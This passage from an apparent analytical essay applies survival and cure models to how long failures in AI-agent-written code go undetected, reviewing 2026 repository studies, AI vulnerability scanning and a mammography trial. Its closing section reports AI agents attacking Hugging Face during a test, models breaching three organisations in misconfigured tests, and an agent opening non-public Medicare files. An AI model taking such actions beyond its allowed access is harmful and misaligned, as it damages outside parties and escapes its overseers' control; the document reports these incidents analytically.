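Putter and Andersen (2026), in *No cure for cure models*, show how ignoring competing events can mislead. They studied 1,406 leukaemia patients after bone marrow transplants, of whom 154 relapsed and 343 died without a relapse. When they treated those deaths as censoring, patients over 30 appeared slightly more likely to be cured. But these patients also died without a relapse at about twice the rate of younger ones. Putter and Andersen conclude that the older patients tended to die in remission rather than be cured. Agents' code with few known failures may likewise not have lasted long enough for anyone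 to find more.

Deletions are fairly easy to see in a version-control system, but rewrites are harder to classify. A rewrite may remove a fault by accident, which is a competing event. It may also copy the fault into the new code, in which case the failure continues and its latency is still measured from the original shipping date. If a programmer noticed the fault and repaired it without filing a report, the rewrite is an unrecorded detection. A company that counted all rewrites as deletions would underestimate the detection hazard most for teams that often repair faults without reporting them.

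### Separating how many from how fast

The third kind of data covers every shipped change, including the large majority in which nobody has found a failure. The records don't show which of these changes are sound and which contain a live failure.

Cancer researchers had a similar problem around 1950, when they wanted to estimate how many patients a treatment had cured. A patient who has not relapsed may be cured or may relapse later. The mixture cure model, which Putter and Andersen trace to papers by Boag in 1949 and by Berkson and Gage in 1952, divides the patients into two groups. For shipped changes it is

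S(t) = p + (1 − p) S₀(t),

where S(t) is the share of changes with no known failure at time t, p is the share in which nobody will ever find one, and S₀(t) is the survival function for the others. If p is 98 percent and 40 percent of the failures that people will find are still live after four weeks, then S(4 weeks) is 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.4, or 98.8 percent.

Each part of the model can have its own regression. *A Multiple Imputation Approach to Distinguish Curative From Life‐Prolonging Effects* describes the usual choice, a logistic regression for whether the event ever happens and a Cox model for when. With z equal to 0 for programmers' changes and 1 for agents', the two equations are

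log[(1 − p)/p] = α₀ + α₁z  and  h(t) = h₀(t) e^(βz).

If agents ship fewer faulty changes and people find the failures equally fast, α₁ is negative and β is zero. Under the latency hypothesis (same rate, slower detection), α₁ is zero and β is negative. The model therefore tests this hypothesis formally, provided the data are sufficient to distinguish the two cases.

They can't do so early on. Suppose programmers and agents each ship 10,000 changes on the same day. Programmers' changes have an escape rate of 2 percent and a mean latency of 20 weeks. Agents' changes have either the same escape rate and twice the latency, or half the escape rate and the same latency. Assuming constant hazards and no more than one failure per change, people will have found these numbers of failures:

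| Weeks after shipping | Programmers (2%, 20 weeks) | Agents, slower detection (2%, 40 weeks) | Agents, fewer failures (1%, 20 weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 | 19 | 18 |
| 8 | 66 | 36 | 33 |
| 26 | 146 | 96 | 73 |
| 52 | 185 | 146 | 93 |
| 104 | 199 | 185 | 99 |

In either case, people have found about half as many failures in agents' changes after four weeks. The share found is approximately (1 − p)ht when t is small, so early data show only the product of the rate and the hazard, and halving either one has the same effect. Even after 26 weeks, the gap between 96 and 73 could be due to chance. After two years the difference is obvious, but by then the company may be using quite different agents.

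Late reports make early data even less reliable. *Learning Survival Models with Right-Censored Reporting Delays* (2025) deals with cases where researchers learn of one event only if a later one happens. For example, an engineer might recognise a failure in week 3 but not report it until week 6. If the company closes its records in week 5, it appears that nobody found anything wrong with the change. The paper models the time to the event together with the time from the event to the report.

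### Reliability growth models

Engineers who had to decide when to stop testing a program and release it tried to estimate the same unknown total. In the 1970s they developed software reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the faults found so far. One of the best known, published by Goel and Okumoto in 1979, is

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt)),

where m(t) is the expected number of faults found by time t, a is the number people would find eventually, and b is the detection hazard of each fault. The columns in the table above follow this formula, with a equal to 200 or 100 and b equal to 1/20 or 1/40 a week.

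The model needs only the dates on which people found faults, so a company can use it without knowing how many changes it shipped. But it shares the cure model's weakness. Early in testing, m(t) is close to abt, so the estimate of a becomes reliable only when the curve begins to flatten.

It also assumes that the program contains a fixed stock of faults, that repairs add no new ones and that people look equally hard throughout. These assumptions roughly fit a program being tested before a yearly release. A product that agents change every day keeps gaining new faults, so the curve may never flatten. If the company adds a scanner, b rises, and the model may overestimate the stock of faults because of the burst of detections. The company could fit a separate curve to each month's code, but the curves for the newest months would have had little time to flatten.

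Putter and Andersen describe another kind of cure model that leads to nearly the same formula, S(t) = exp(−θQ(t)). Researchers devised it for the growth of cancer cells, but for software θ can be the average number of discoverable failures per change and Q(t) the share of those failures found by time t. Unlike the mixture model, it allows one change to contain several failures. This hardly matters at 2 failures per 100 changes, because 1 − e^(−0.02), or 1.98 percent, of changes would contain at least one. It could matter for an agent that ships a whole feature as one change.

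### When the curve only seems to level off

Analysts usually estimate p from the height at which the Kaplan-Meier curve for all changes levels off. If follow-up ends too early, they count the slowest failures as sound changes. *Testing for Sufficient Follow‐Up in Survival Data With a Cure Fraction* (Yuen and Musta, 2026) proposes treating follow-up as long enough when at most a small share, such as 1 percent, of the events that will ever happen is still to come. With a constant hazard and a mean latency of 40 weeks, reaching the 1 percent threshold takes 184 weeks, or about three and a half years.

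Yuen and Musta's test checks whether events have become rare enough by the end of follow-up. It assumes that events do not become more frequent again later, and the analyst has to name a time after which an event is almost impossible. Yuen and Musta consider it safer to assume that follow-up is too short unless there is strong evidence otherwise, because wrongly treating it as long enough leads to wrong conclusions about how many are cured.

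Putter and Andersen show that a plateau in a survival curve can be badly misleading when the hazard comes in waves. They simulated 5,000 cases in which everyone eventually has the event, so the true cured fraction was zero. With follow-up of two to three time units, the curves levelled off at about 55 percent, and standard tests indicated both that some cases were cured and that follow-up was sufficient. With follow-up of six to seven units, the curves levelled off at about 25 percent.

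They admit the example looks contrived, but software can easily behave like this. A fault in the code for annual tax statements may appear only in January, so a curve that ends in November would look flat. Audits every six months would also produce flat stretches, because nobody looks for failures between audits.

### Sound changes and failures nobody will find

Putter and Andersen think cure models should rarely be used in medicine. Everyone eventually dies, so no one is cured of death, and for other events they prefer to model what actually happens to patients, including death from other causes. Their objection is weaker for software, because a sound change has no failure to find. They are still right about competing events. All code is eventually deleted or retired, and an analysis of shipped changes has to allow for that.

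A more serious difficulty is that p includes two kinds of changes. Some are sound, and others contain a failure that nobody will ever find. If e is the escape rate and d is the share of escaped failures that people eventually find, then

1 − p = e × d.

A value of 1.8 percent could mean that 2 percent of changes contain a failure and people find nine in ten of them, or that 3.6 percent do and people find half. If people never find a large share of agents' failures, agents will appear in the model to ship fewer faulty changes.

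Putter and Andersen show the danger with a mathematical example, though its rates are far higher than any company's. In software terms, half of the programmers' changes contain a failure. In one version of the model, a third of the agents' changes do, and people find those failures twice as fast as the programmers'. In another, two thirds do, and the hazard starts at the programmers' level but falls so quickly that half of the agents' failures are never found. Both versions predict the same data at every point. Standard statistical software assumes proportional hazards and would therefore fit the first version, so agents would appear to make fewer mistakes than programmers when they might be making more.

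To choose between such explanations, a company needs an estimate of the escape rate that doesn't depend on ordinary detection, such as one from a random audit. Suppose audits put the escape rate at 2 percent for both groups, while the cure model estimates 1 − p at 1.8 percent for programmers and 1.2 percent for agents. People would then eventually find 90 percent of programmers' failures but only 60 percent of agents'.

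## What records of AI-written software show

Public repositories now contain enough code labelled as the work of AI agents for researchers to track it after a project merges it into its main version. Four large studies from 2026 do this. They record when somebody changed a line, fixed a bug or removed questionable code, but not when anyone first recognised a failure. They also date each change from when it enters the repository, although users may not receive it until the next release.

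### Bug fixes on agents' lines

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed the lines that agents and people added to 182 open-source projects between May 2025 and May 2026. For each line, they looked for the first later commit that changed or removed it. They used the commit messages and the files involved to sort these commits into bug fixes, new features, formatting and other types. They used Cox models to compare agents' lines with people's lines in the same project.

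| Event | Hazard ratio, agents to people | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any later change | 1.11 | 0.85 to 1.45 |
| Any corrective change | 1.49 | 1.05 to 2.12 |
| Bug fix | 1.51 | 1.06 to 2.16 |
| Security fix | 1.20 | 0.82 to 1.75 |
| Revert | 1.42 | 0.57 to 3.54 |

Overall, developers changed lines written by AI agents about as often as lines written by people, but bug fixes changed agents' lines about 50 percent more often. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0 percent of agents' lines and 2.7 percent of people's.

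The raw totals seem to show the opposite, with 75.8 percent of agents' lines unchanged by the end of the study, compared with 65.6 percent of people's. But agents' lines were newer on average, so developers had less time to change them, and the totals also mix busy projects with quiet ones.

This study counts each repaired line as an event, so it measures time to repair, not time to detection. Other agents made almost half of the bug fixes to lines written by agents. If they repair known bugs faster than people do, the hazard ratio would be above 1 even if bugs in agents' and people's code took equally long to detect. A single failure can also count many times, because a fix that rewrites 200 lines produces 200 events.

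Even if every repair immediately followed detection, a higher bug-fix hazard could mean either more bugs or faster detection. The first row of the table below is an invented case that matches the 2.7 percent for people's lines, and the other three match the 4.0 percent for agents' lines. Each assumes a constant hazard.

| | Lines with a fault | Mean time to fix | Fixed by day 30 | Fixed by day 180 | Share of the 180-day fixes made by day 30 |
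|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's lines | 5% | 33 weeks | 0.6% | 2.7% | 22% |
| Agents' lines, same faults found faster | 5% | 16 weeks | 1.2% | 4.0% | 29% |
| Agents' lines, more faults at the same speed | 7.4% | 33 weeks | 0.9% | 4.0% | 22% |
| Agents' lines, many more faults found slowly | 12% | 63 weeks | 0.8% | 4.0% | 20% |

The last column would help to tell these cases apart. Xia and Miller mark day 30 on their graphs but give numbers only for the 180-day shares. They write that the curve for corrective changes to agents' code rises above the curve for people's code early on, and that the two then stay roughly parallel. This suggests that most of the extra fixes come early, as they would if people found agents' faults faster. It could also mean that agents make more of the mistakes that show up at once. But when Xia and Miller calculated separate hazard ratios for the first 21 days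 and the time after, they could not distinguish the two ratios, which fits better with agents' code having more faults, found at the same speed as those in people's code.

As with the cure model, early data show only the product of the fault rate and the detection hazard. With a bug-fix ratio of 1.5, agents' lines would have to contain three times as many faults as people's for their detection hazard to be half as high.

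Xia and Miller ran a security scanner on each commit, which finds faults without depending on anyone noticing them. It gave 1.14 times as many warnings per line in agents' code as in people's, and 1.51 times as many severe ones. If bugs followed the same ratios, the detection hazard for agents' lines would be between 1.0 and 1.3 times that for people's. But security warnings are a poor guide to ordinary bugs, so this is only weak evidence that detection is not much slower for agents' code.

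They also found that when agents' share of a project's code was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a commit in the following month was a bug fix were about 8 percent higher. If agents had slowed detection without introducing more faults, the number of fixes should have dipped for a while after a project began using them. The higher odds therefore suggest more faults or faster detection, unless the projects that used agents most were also under more pressure to fix bugs.

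### Projects that merge code without review

The difference between agents' and people's lines varied widely from project to project. Xia and Miller tested six characteristics that might explain the variation, and only the share of pull requests merged without review had a statistically significant effect. For each additional 10 percentage points of unreviewed pull requests, the hazard ratio for agents' lines was about 6 percent higher.

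This ratio counts any later change to a line, including changes that aren't bug fixes. The six characteristics together explained only 6 percent of the variation between projects. Xia and Miller write that weak testing was also associated with a higher ratio. But in their table, the ratio was higher in projects where test files made up more of the changes, and that result was not significant.

If skipping review does cause more rework, the simplest explanation is that faults escape that a reviewer would have caught. That would raise the escape rate but would not show how long escaped faults go undetected. Faults would also go undetected for longer if the same projects pay little attention to merged code, but the study did not measure this.

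### Code that nobody changes

*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) measured how long each line of code went before its first change, whatever the purpose of the change. The first version covered about 200,000 units of code in 201 projects and reported a hazard ratio of 0.842, meaning that developers changed agents' code more slowly than people's. The revised version follows 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 projects until the end of 2025. It leaves out code that tools generated or that projects copied from elsewhere. The main hazard ratio is now 0.83, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.75 to 0.93.

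That figure gives every pull request the same weight. If every line has the same weight instead, the ratio is 0.91 and the interval runs from 0.69 to 1.20, so the difference could be due to chance. A few enormous pull requests dominate this second calculation. One of them contributed 41.6 percent of the lines from Devin, a coding agent. Xia and Miller treated each line as a separate case, so large changes may have strongly influenced their results too.

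The ratio also fell over time, from 1.01 in the first two weeks to 0.85 between then and day 90, and to 0.65 afterwards. Over the first 150 days, agents' lines stayed unchanged for an average of only 2.2 days longer than people's, which is not a significant difference. Most of the effect came from GitHub's Copilot and OpenAI's Codex, while Devin's lines fared about the same as people's. All the pull requests date from before August 2025, so the results may not apply to the agents companies use now.

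Code can go unchanged because it works, because nobody has noticed that it doesn't, because its job no longer matters, or because it is so hard to understand that developers avoid touching it. Both slower detection of failures and better code would therefore make agents' code go unchanged for longer.

Rahman and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by looking at why developers changed the code. If agents' code lasted longer only because its defects surfaced later, they reasoned, bug fixes would make up a larger share of the changes to it. The shares were similar, at 35.6 percent of the commits that changed agents' lines and 32.5 percent of those that changed people's lines. They concluded that defects showed no sign of surfacing later within the period they studied.

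This test is flawed because slower detection would at first lower the share of modifications that are bug fixes. Suppose agents and people each ship 1,000 changes, and 100 in each group contain a fault. During follow-up, developers modify 200 changes in each group for other reasons. They also fix 60 of the people's faults but only 35 of the agents'. Bug fixes then make up 23 percent of modifications to people's changes and 15 percent for agents' changes. In the real data, the share is slightly higher for agents' changes, which is evidence against the possibility that agents' code has the same number of faults but they are found more slowly. But agents' code could still contain more faults, and those faults could take longer to find.

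Multiplying the overall hazard ratio of 0.83 by the ratio of the two bug-fix shares gives a bug-fix ratio of about 0.9, compared with Xia and Miller's 1.5. This estimate is rough because the hazard ratio is based on lines and the shares on commits. Rahman and colleagues point out that the studies cover different periods and classify commits differently, but they did not test whether these differences explain the disagreement.

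Classifying commits by keyword can easily bias a comparison between agents' and people's code. Rahman and colleagues counted a keyword only if it appeared as a whole word. When they also let keywords match parts of words, "auth" matched the "Co-authored-by" line that agents add to their commits. The share of commits labelled as testing or security work then rose from 3.9 to 29.7 percent for agents' lines and from 3.5 to 18.8 percent for people's.

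They also cite a study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues whose results are closer to Xia and Miller's. It found that 3.68 percent of agents' pull requests were followed by a fix within 30 days, compared with 2.34 percent of people's. The ratio is 1.57, close to the ratio of 1.48 at 180 days in Xia and Miller's data. If the two studies were comparable, this would suggest that agents' code has more faults than people's but that they are found at the same speed, because faster detection alone should produce a larger ratio early on. But one study counts pull requests and the other counts lines, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

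### Warnings that stay in the code

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) used static analysis tools, which inspect code without running it, to find problems whether or not a developer had fixed them. They compared the code before and after each of 302,579 commits by five AI assistants, and the tools flagged 484,366 new issues. They tracked 464,900 of these issues to the latest version of each project and found that 105,364, or 22.7 percent, were still present.

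This figure does not measure how long issues went undetected. The tools flag an issue as soon as they inspect the code, and the study does not record whether any developer had seen it. A developer might have read the warning on the first day and decided to leave the code alone. About 89 percent of the issues were "code smells", such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain but do not necessarily make it behave wrongly.

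An issue can also disappear without anyone noticing it. Liu and colleagues counted an issue as resolved if somebody had deleted or rewritten the file. They also scanned commits on all branches, so an issue on a branch that nobody merged into the main version would presumably count as resolved too.

The age of the issues made surprisingly little difference:

| Time since the commit | Issues still present |
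|---|---|
| Less than 3 months | 21.3% |
| 3–6 months | 28.2% |
| 6–9 months | 19.4% |
| More than 9 months | 22.8% |

If developers removed issues at a constant rate and removed nearly 80 percent within three months, only about 1 percent would be left after nine. One explanation is that developers remove most issues soon after the commit and leave the rest alone. Another is that older and newer commits contain different kinds of issue.

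Some individual cases are closer to escaped failures. In the Firecrawl project, Devin wrote a call with an undefined variable, which caused an error whenever it ran. The maintainer fixed it after 42 days. Copilot made a similar mistake in Intel's librealsense, which the maintainer fixed after more than three weeks. Both times are upper limits on detection latency because they run until the fix.

Liu and colleagues did not compare AI-written commits with human-written ones because they thought unrecorded AI use would make any human comparison group unreliable. So their results can't show whether problems last longer in AI-written code than in human-written code.

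### Fewer known bugs in agents' pull requests

Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with 2,275 by people, all from Python projects with more than 100 stars on GitHub. They found bug fixes by searching commit messages for words such as "bug" and "fix", then used the SZZ algorithm to trace each fix to the change that introduced the bug. Agents' pull requests were slightly less likely than people's to contain a commit that introduced a bug.

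Mazloomzadeh and colleagues divided the time between each project's first and last agent pull request into four equal periods. The share of bug-inducing pull requests was lower for agents in every period, but the difference was statistically significant only in the last, where it was still very small.

The study includes only bugs fixed by November 20, 2025, when data collection ended, so if agents' bugs took longer to detect, the study would miss more of them and agents would look better. The researchers sampled equal numbers of pull requests from agents and people in each project and period, which gave both groups about the same follow-up time but does not remove this bias.

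For example, suppose 10 percent of pull requests in both groups contain a failure. People's failures take 20 weeks on average to find and agents' take 40, with constant hazards. If follow-up lasts 24 weeks for the first period and 4 weeks for the last, the shares with a known failure would be:

| Period | People's pull requests | Agents' pull requests | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.0% | 4.5% | 0.65 |
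| Last | 1.8% | 1.0% | 0.52 |

Agents appear to ship fewer failures in both periods, and their advantage is larger in relative terms in the later period, which has the shorter follow-up. The real results are consistent with this pattern, but they are also consistent with agents making slightly fewer mistakes and improving over time, or with the later period containing more pull requests.

SZZ cannot trace bugs caused by missing code, so it may also have missed more bugs in one group than in the other. If agents leave out more checks than people do, the agents' share of known bugs would be too low, regardless of how long their bugs took to detect.

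### How much review agents' changes receive

If Bainbridge's argument applies here, reviewers may pay less attention to agents' work, particularly once it has a good record. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found little sign of this in the same sample. The median pull request received one comment in both groups, and the average was higher for agents (2.24, compared with 1.54). Pull requests in the two groups changed similar amounts of code, and those from agents were merged slightly sooner.

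Reviewers left clearly more comments on Devin's pull requests than on comparable human ones, and slightly fewer on Codex's. Comment counts are only a rough measure of reviewers' effort, because a reviewer can read a change carefully without commenting, and additional comments may mean that the change had more problems.

Two of Devin's pull requests to a project called Instructor show why a decline in discussion is hard to interpret. The reviewer asked for several revisions to the first, at one point telling Devin not to edit a file. Much later, the same reviewer approved the second with minimal discussion after it passed 13 of 15 automated checks. Devin may have improved, the second task may have been easier, or the reviewer may have come to trust Devin. Across the whole sample, agents' pull requests received more comments than people's in all four periods, so the example does not reflect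 a general decline in attention to agents' work.

This agrees with what He and colleagues found at one company. But both studies compare agents' and people's work from the same period, so they could miss a decline in review that affects both kinds of work, like the one Bodkin and colleagues found.

### The missing escape rate

If agents' and people's changes had the same escape rate, the four studies would point in different directions:

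| Study | Event | Agents compared with people | Implication if escape rates are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and Miller | Bug fix on a line | Hazard ratio 1.5 | Faster detection or repair |
| Rahman and colleagues | Any change to a line | Hazard ratio 0.83, or roughly 0.9 for bug fixes | Little difference |
| Liu and colleagues | Disappearance of a tool's warning | No comparison | None |
| Mazloomzadeh and colleagues | Fix traced to a pull request | Slightly smaller share | Slightly slower detection or repair |

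None of the studies establishes that failures escape at the same rate from AI-written and human-written code, so they neither confirm nor refute the prediction that automation slows detection. But Xia and Miller found more early bug fixes on agents' lines. This is evidence against a large slowdown at equal escape rates, which should have produced fewer early fixes.

Rahman and colleagues' data include about 840 corrective commits that changed agents' lines and 1,220 that changed people's. Even allowing for similar latencies within a project, that is probably enough to detect a one-third reduction in the hazard, so the number of cases is not the main obstacle. Researchers could separate detection from repair by looking up when somebody first reported each bug.

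Report dates would still cover only the failures that people had found, so the escape rate is the more important missing measurement. A random audit of agents' and people's changes from mid-2025 could estimate it. Counting the faults that nobody had reported by then would also show how many failures in each group were still live more than a year after the merge.

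## Automated detectors and delays in finding AI agent incidents

Auditing thousands of old changes by hand would be slow, but software can do much of the searching. AI systems can read code that has shown no sign of trouble, and they do not tire after half an hour. A company can also rerun them on all the code it has shipped whenever a better model comes out. Automation could therefore shorten detection delays even if people monitor badly, and Bainbridge herself wanted automatic alarms to do the monitoring.

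In the earlier model, a live failure shows e signs a week and people recognise each one with probability p. A scanner that examines the code adds a term that does not depend on signs:

h = e × p + s,

where s is the rate at which the scanner finds the failure. Suppose a failure shows a sign once every 100 weeks and people recognise half of the signs. The hazard is 0.005 a week and the mean latency is 200 weeks. If a scanner has a 5 percent chance of finding the failure each week, the mean drops to about 18 weeks. Scanning can also grow with output, so it need not become diluted as human checking does.

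The same scanner would narrow any relative gap between the detection rates for agents' and people's failures. If the detection hazard is 0.25 a week for people's failures and 0.125 for agents', the hazard ratio is 0.5. If the scanner adds 0.25 to both, the ratio rises to 0.75. This assumes that the scanner finds both kinds of failure equally well and that each run has an independent chance of finding them. If the scanner cannot detect a certain kind of mistake, running it again will not help.

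### Old flaws that AI systems have found

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used a new model to search widely used programs for flaws an attacker could exploit. The model found a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that would let an attacker crash a machine over the network. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

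The model also found a flaw in FFmpeg, a video-processing library. A programmer made the underlying mistake in 2003, but it became a vulnerability only in 2010, when somebody reorganised the code. Carlini and colleagues count from 2010, which fits the rule of dating a failure from when the code first goes wrong. Since then, human reviewers and every fuzzer had missed it. A fuzzer is a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs and watches for crashes.

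A third old flaw was in curl, a program for transferring data. The security company AISLE found it with its own AI tool. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that the release that fixed it also fixed 17 others.

| Program | Flaw dates from | Age when found in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD | 1998 | 27 years |
| curl | March 22, 2001 | 25 years |
| FFmpeg | 2010 | 16 years |

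People wrote this code long before AI agents existed, so these cases show how long failures in human work can go undetected. They are also extreme cases, because Carlini and colleagues picked examples they found interesting and could not discuss the vulnerabilities that were still unpatched, which were more than 99 percent of those they had found. Very old flaws were also found before these tools existed. daniel.haxx.se's *A twenty-five years old curl bug* (2024) reports that the curl project fixed a 9,039-day-old flaw in December 2024, and that the median curl vulnerability had existed for 2,583 days when fixed.

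### How long vulnerabilities usually last

Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, studied 5,914 publicly recorded vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects and estimated the time from the commit that introduced each one to the commit that fixed it. The average was 1,501 days, or about four years, and the median was 1,078 days. Project averages ran from 758 days for Chromium, the basis of Google's browser, to 3,169 days for the network tool Tcpdump. On 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origin was already known, the method overestimated the average by 117 days. *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* found that half of the vulnerabilities it examined remained unfixed for more than a year.

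The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution, as a constant hazard would produce. But they include repair time and exclude undiscovered vulnerabilities, so they are only a rough guide to how long detection takes.

The average vulnerability lifetime also rose by about 43 days a year. One possible explanation is that programmers are introducing fewer vulnerabilities, so more of those left to find are old. Another is that they are introducing as many as before while the code gets older. Alexopoulos and colleagues think the second is more likely, because the distribution of lifetimes kept its shape.

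The second explanation requires no change in how well people detect vulnerabilities, because right truncation shortens observed lifetimes most in young projects. If programmers introduce flaws at a steady rate and the true mean latency is ten years, flaws found in the project's tenth year will be about 4.2 years old on average, and those found in its fifteenth year about 5.7.

### Why a better detector finds older failures

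A better detector can raise the average age of the failures people find. Suppose 100 failures escape every January. Ordinary use exposes 90 of them after an average of six months. The other 10 show no signs and nobody finds them, so after 20 years the product contains 200 hidden failures. The company then buys a scanner and runs it every July, finding half of the hidden failures each time.

| Year | Failures found | Average age when found | Hidden failures left |
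|---|---|---|---|
| Last year without the scanner | 90 | 0.5 years | 200 |
| 1st year with it | 195 | 5.9 years | 105 |
| 2nd | 148 | 4.4 years | 58 |
| 3rd | 124 | 3.1 years | 34 |
| 5th | 106 | 1.4 years | 16 |
| 10th | 100 | 0.6 years | 10 |

Detection improves at once, but the average age of found failures rises almost twelvefold in the first year. Even after ten years, the average is slightly higher than before the scanner, because the old average left out the failures that nobody could find. If the scanner had merely found the 90 ordinary failures sooner, the average age would have fallen immediately.

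Alexopoulos and colleagues expected a similar rise and fall after fuzzers came into wide use around 2016. They compared memory-related vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, which fuzzers are best at finding, with other kinds and saw no difference in the trend. One possible reason is that new fuzzing methods kept finding old flaws. For example, a researcher reported a batch of vulnerabilities in Linux's USB code in 2017 and another in 2019. The data also leave out many quick detections. Developers had fixed more than 3,000 Linux bugs found by one fuzzer, but most never entered the vulnerability database, in some cases because the fix came before the next release.

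Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, proposed on his blog, daniel.haxx.se (2026), that the age of newly found vulnerabilities could show how close a project is to having no bugs. He reasoned that if tools can find nearly every bug, they should soon be finding only recent ones. By April 2026, neither the average age of curl's vulnerabilities nor the rate of bug fixes had started to fall, so he concluded that curl was not close to zero bugs.

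That conclusion is reasonable, but the graphs can't show whether detection has improved. In the fifth year of the example, the average age is still well above its starting point, even though the scanner has removed more than 90 percent of the hidden failures. Stenberg's averages also cover every vulnerability ever reported in curl, so new reports change them slowly. A company would learn more by planting failures in each release and measuring the share found within six months.

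### Findings that wait for people

Users remain at risk from a known flaw until somebody fixes it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a programme in which the company and about 50 partners use the model Mythos Preview to look for vulnerabilities. By May 22, 2026, the model had flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic and outside security firms checked 1,752 of those the model had rated serious and found that 1,587 were real. But of the 530 serious vulnerabilities that Anthropic had reported to the projects' maintainers, only 75 had been patched.

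Five months into Anthropic's Project Glasswing, the security company VulnCheck counted 202 fixes and calculated that 9.8 percent of the findings had reached a maintainer. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier found the low number of patches suspicious and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details. Anthropic gives several reasons for the low number, including the usual 90-day disclosure period and a shortage of people to check and repair the flaws. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

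The model flagged flaws before anyone who could fix them knew about them, so the length of the delay depends on whether a tool's flag counts as detection. About one in ten of the serious flags that people checked was wrong. A record of AI-found failures therefore needs separate dates for the tool's report, a person's confirmation and the maintainer's first knowledge of the problem. Companies that scan their own code can reach the last two sooner. Anthropic reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing the model.

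One scan may also miss many vulnerabilities. Mythos found one in curl in early May 2026, and a community effort then found the 18 that SecurityWeek describes. In late August, AISLE reported six more. It said OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had earlier found none. AISLE sells a competing tool, but curl's maintainers confirmed all six.

In November, Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed 5, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and rejected 4. He adds that AI tools tend to find problems no user has ever encountered. In the model above, these failures have a very small e, so a scanner shortens their latency most but often prevents little harm. Finding them can still prevent more harm in some cases, because attackers look for such flaws on purpose. The same service also found one of the worst curl vulnerabilities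 in a long time.

### AI review before release

AI can also check changes before they ship, which could reduce the escape rate. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) studied GitHub's Copilot Reviewer, an AI tool that comments on pull requests. The study compared 689 maintainers who began using the tool with 1,902 who did not. After adoption, maintainers handled about 10 percent more pull requests, with about 14 percent more review comments on each.

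Xu and colleagues also used a Cox model to measure how quickly maintainers merged pull requests. Compared with pull requests that Copilot had not reviewed, those it had reviewed were merged slightly faster if they came from people (hazard ratio 1.042) and more slowly if they came from bots (0.785). The slower merging may be due more to the bots than to the review, since the comparison group includes people's pull requests. The bot result is also weak evidence about AI agents, because only 13 of the 119 bot accounts were agents and the rest followed fixed rules.

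The study does not follow any pull request after the merge, so it does not measure how many failures escape or how long they take to detect. Xu and colleagues treat merging as a sign of quality, but a maintainer might merge a change sooner either because the AI caught its faults or because an AI review made a careful reading seem unnecessary. After adoption, people's pull requests also had about 14 percent fewer added lines, which by itself could lower the escape rate per change.

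MASAI, a large Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, counted the cancers that screening missed. Researchers randomly assigned women to ordinary screening or screening with AI. According to Lund University, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group, the system estimated the risk of cancer, sent each scan to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the number of interval cancers, which its abstract defines as breast cancers that screening did not detect but that doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. HealthDay (2026) gives the rates for 105,934 women as 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without it.

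That is about 82 cancers compared with 93. The 12 percent reduction could be due to chance, because the true rate with AI could plausibly be from about 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. But the trial met its main aim of showing that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, reports that AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44 percent. Less human checking therefore did not noticeably increase the number of missed cancers that surfaced within two years.

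Interval cancers are an imperfect measure of escaped failures. Some may have developed after the screening, and the count excludes cancers that stayed hidden until the next round. Randomisation should make both problems about equal in the two groups, and women in both groups would notice symptoms in the same way, so a difference in interval cancers would mostly reflect what the screening missed.

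The trial also illustrates the difference between failures that surface quickly and those that surface slowly. AI-supported screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, 1.4 more than screening without AI, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. If both estimates are right, most of the additional cancers would not have surfaced before the next screening. A software company that counted only the bugs reported soon after release could similarly miss most of the benefit of a better detector.

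MASAI tests the use of AI to read screening scans, which changes who does the checking but not the women being screened. It supports the view that automated checking can work well, but it doesn't show that failures in automated work are as easy to find as failures in human work.

### Dates of the 2026 agent incidents

In 2026, AI agents also caused incidents outside the code they wrote. On July 11–13, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their cybersecurity skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI found on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its August report.

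On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. In another case, whose dates are less certain, an OpenAI agent reportedly opened non-public files on an Australian Medicare portal on June 18. OpenAI reportedly learned of this in August and told the Australian government on September 10.

| Incident | Event | Detection | Disclosure | Time from event to detection |
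|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 11–13 | By July 16 (traced to OpenAI's agents on July 20) | July 16 | At most 5 days |
| Anthropic's tests | From April | By July 30 | July 30 | Up to 120 days for the earliest breach |
| Medicare portal (reported dates) | June 18 | August | September 10 | 44–74 days |

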